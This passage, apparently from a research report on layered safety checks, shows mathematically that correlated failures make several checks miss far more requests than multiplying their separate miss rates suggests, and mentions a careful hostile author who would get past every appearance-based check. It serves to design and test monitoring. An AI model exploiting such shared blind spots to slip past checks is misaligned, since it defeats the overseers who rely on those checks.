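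Real checks will usually fall between these extremes. If they miss requests at rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss a request with probability

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3.7%, almost four times the result for independent checks.

The error from assuming that checks fail independently grows as more checks are added. Suppose that five of the 100 hard requests ask for a year's worth of research overnight, and that every check ignores dates. Each check misses those five and another five at random. Multiplying the miss rates of five such checks gives a combined rate of 1 in 100,000, but all five checks miss the same five requests, so the true rate is at least 5 in 100, about 5,000 times the calculated one.

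Many checks share weaknesses. Asking one predictor several questions still relies on a single model, and in the EvalDetectBench study the benefit of combining questions levelled off at about five to seven. Evaluators from different developers often make the same mistakes, and the careful hostile author described by Hubinger and colleagues would get past every check based on appearance. Cohen and colleagues had a similar concern about relying on the lowest probability from several models.

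Developers need to test the checks together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. If none of 100 hard test requests gets past every check, the true rate of joint misses could still be about 3%. Combining checks that use different information helps. For example, human trials can show that a task would take a person more than a day, while a running total of improbability can flag a chain of easy tasks whose results appear too quickly.
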